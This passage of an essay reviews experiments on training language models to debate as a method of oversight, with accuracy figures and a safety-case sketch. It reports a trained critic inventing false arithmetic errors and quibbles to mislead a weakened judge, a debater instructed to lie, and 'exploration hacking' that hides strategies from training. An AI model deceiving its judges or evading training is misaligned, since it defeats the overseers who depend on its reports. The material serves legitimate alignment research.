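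This problem gets worse as debates get longer. Suppose a debater gets credit for honesty only if she tells no lies, and Alice lies in 20% of her statements. If she makes ten statements, cutting that rate to 10% raises her chance of telling no lies from 11% to 35%, so training has something to reinforce. If she makes fifty, the same cut raises her chance from almost zero to 0.5%, so there would hardly ever be an honest debate to reward.

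A commenter suggested that lying less might still be the better strategy if a debate ends as soon as someone is caught lying, since the more frequent liar will usually be caught first. If Alice lies in 10% of her statements and Bob in 20%, they speak simultaneously, and every lie is caught immediately, Alice wins about 69% of the debates that have a winner. The commenter warned that this depends on judges punishing lies about side issues, because a debater who is about to be caught will argue that the point is irrelevant. Such a rule also has the drawback Demski noticed, that it rewards debaters for avoiding statements that anyone can check.

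Kenton and colleagues have some relevant evidence, because they also trained models that began with instructions to be dishonest. They told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she mostly did, sometimes clumsily, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Late in training she was ignoring the instruction and solving most of the problems, and her peak accuracy was about the same as that of a normally instructed Alice.

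However, this was an easier task than the one that worried Barnes and colleagues. Each solution ends in a single answer, so the judge could reward Alice immediately whenever she happened to give the right one, and she didn't need to get through a long argument without a lie. Kenton and colleagues also call their test relatively mild, since a model that follows an instruction to mislead may be much easier to correct than one that has learned to do so. Training didn't correct Bob in the same way. When they told him to push a weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, he kept inventing errors in Alice's arithmetic, and the judge kept believing him.

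### Training debaters to win arguments about stories

In the first attempt to train language models for debate as a method of oversight, Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning to train Claude for single-turn debates, but judges didn't become significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used much the same set-up as Khan and colleagues, in which debaters argue assigned sides of QuALITY reading questions and the judge can see only the passages they quote.

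The debater was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, which is small. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the team had trained to give verdicts like those of people in earlier experiments. Training worked as follows:

1. The model learned the basics from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. It then debated a copy of itself for two turns. On each turn, one side wrote two alternative speeches, which produced four versions of the debate.
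3. The judge read all four and gave its confidence in that side. Each speech's score was the average confidence across the versions that included it.
4. Training made the model more likely to write the better speech of each pair, and less likely to write the worse one.

None of this used the correct answers. By the end, the model won 67% of its debates against versions of itself from other stages of training, up from 31% before self-play. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it rose on both easier and harder questions.

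The team also trained advisers who faced no opponent and tested three ways of using them. The figures below are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, right half the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with one adviser, but seven of those points came from reading a case for each answer, without either side replying to the other. Judges were also just as accurate after one turn, when debaters can't reply to each other, as after two. The 2018 proposal assumes that lies are easy to refute, and this experiment gives little sign that refutation helped.

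But having an opponent during training did seem to matter. As debaters improved, the number of words they quoted from the story almost doubled. Advisers quoted less as they improved, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches was repeated from the first. The advisers' success also carried over poorly to another judge, apparently because they had learned what worked on the original one. Across the stages of training, win rates with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for advisers.

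The experiment provides limited evidence about whether training produces honest debaters because it assigned their sides. One debater in every pair had to defend a wrong answer, so the model spent half its practice arguing for falsehoods. Assigning sides prevents debaters from forgetting how lies work, but it also meant that Arnesen and colleagues couldn't observe whether a debater free to choose its answer would settle on the truth.

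### What a trained critic learns to do

Kenton and colleagues came closer to the original proposal, because Alice chose her own answer and only Bob had a fixed role. They had good reason to expect a critic to help with training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in the three pairings where a critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward.

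Kenton and colleagues first instructed Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and points out only errors that change the answer. But his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice's solution, whether or not it was right. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did and had learned to raise quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. He ended up behaving the same way when the researchers told him to attack instead.

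The reward therefore determined Bob's behavior, and the instructions made no lasting difference. This supports Hubinger's concern about debaters who must argue for things they don't believe. It doesn't show what objective the network had learned, because the network would have behaved the same way whether it sought only to win or had some further objective.

The obvious fixes, letting debates end in a draw or using a ready-made critic that didn't train with Alice, worked no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to learn alongside her.

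In the MATS experiment, by contrast, the critic increasingly fooled the judge. Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems may explain the difference. The MATS model could already solve most of its problems, so the team had to weaken it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic with few real errors to find can improve mainly by making false accusations sound better. If that is the explanation, it's a bad sign for later stages of training, when a good Alice will leave Bob few real errors to find.

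### Does debate cost too much?

Irving and colleagues worried that learning to debate might leave a network weaker than competing networks. They had some hope because other training methods also need extra networks that developers later discard, and because looking for objections to one's own ideas is a good way to think. They also argued that people may not want to rely on answers that no system can explain.

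Hubinger was more concerned about the judges. Self-play had worked very well for Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, but a computer scores those games instantly, while debate needs a person to judge it. Developers could train a model to predict people's verdicts, as the 2018 paper suggested, but he thought this could create its own safety problems.

Self-play in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues needed about 20,000 verdicts. At ten minutes each, the limit Barnes and colleagues set for their judges, these would take people more than 3,300 hours, for a gain of four points on one kind of question. Arnesen and colleagues instead used a model judge trained on people's verdicts, which saved this time but carried the risk Hubinger described.

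Kenton and colleagues found other drawbacks. To keep two-player training stable, they had to cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the network, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each training batch went towards Alice's solutions, so she took longer to reach her best accuracy. Alice and Bob also shared a network, and learning one role may have interfered with learning the other. Separate networks would have needed twice the memory.

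Still, Alice's accuracy peaked slightly higher with a critic than without one, so there was no sign of the weakening that Irving and colleagues feared. The team tested only mathematics, though, and would have missed a loss of ability elsewhere.

### What a safety case would still have to prove

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting, in this case an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The sketch assumes that training gets close to the best equilibrium strategies, which nobody can yet verify. One obstacle is exploration hacking, where debaters avoid trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. They might, for example, never use a good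 counterargument they want to hide. One proposed test is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't exploration hacking. But Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and strongly expect that it will require new ways of looking inside networks. The sketch also assumes that obfuscated arguments don't win, that human judgments are reliable enough on the questions people have to settle, and that continued training during use keeps errors rare. Even if all this holds, the argument only limits how often the system goes wrong, so it covers settings where a few bad actions can't do much damage. The sketch avoids part of Hubinger's problem because it doesn't require proof that the network has the right aims, but safety then depends on how well developers can contain the system's mistakes.
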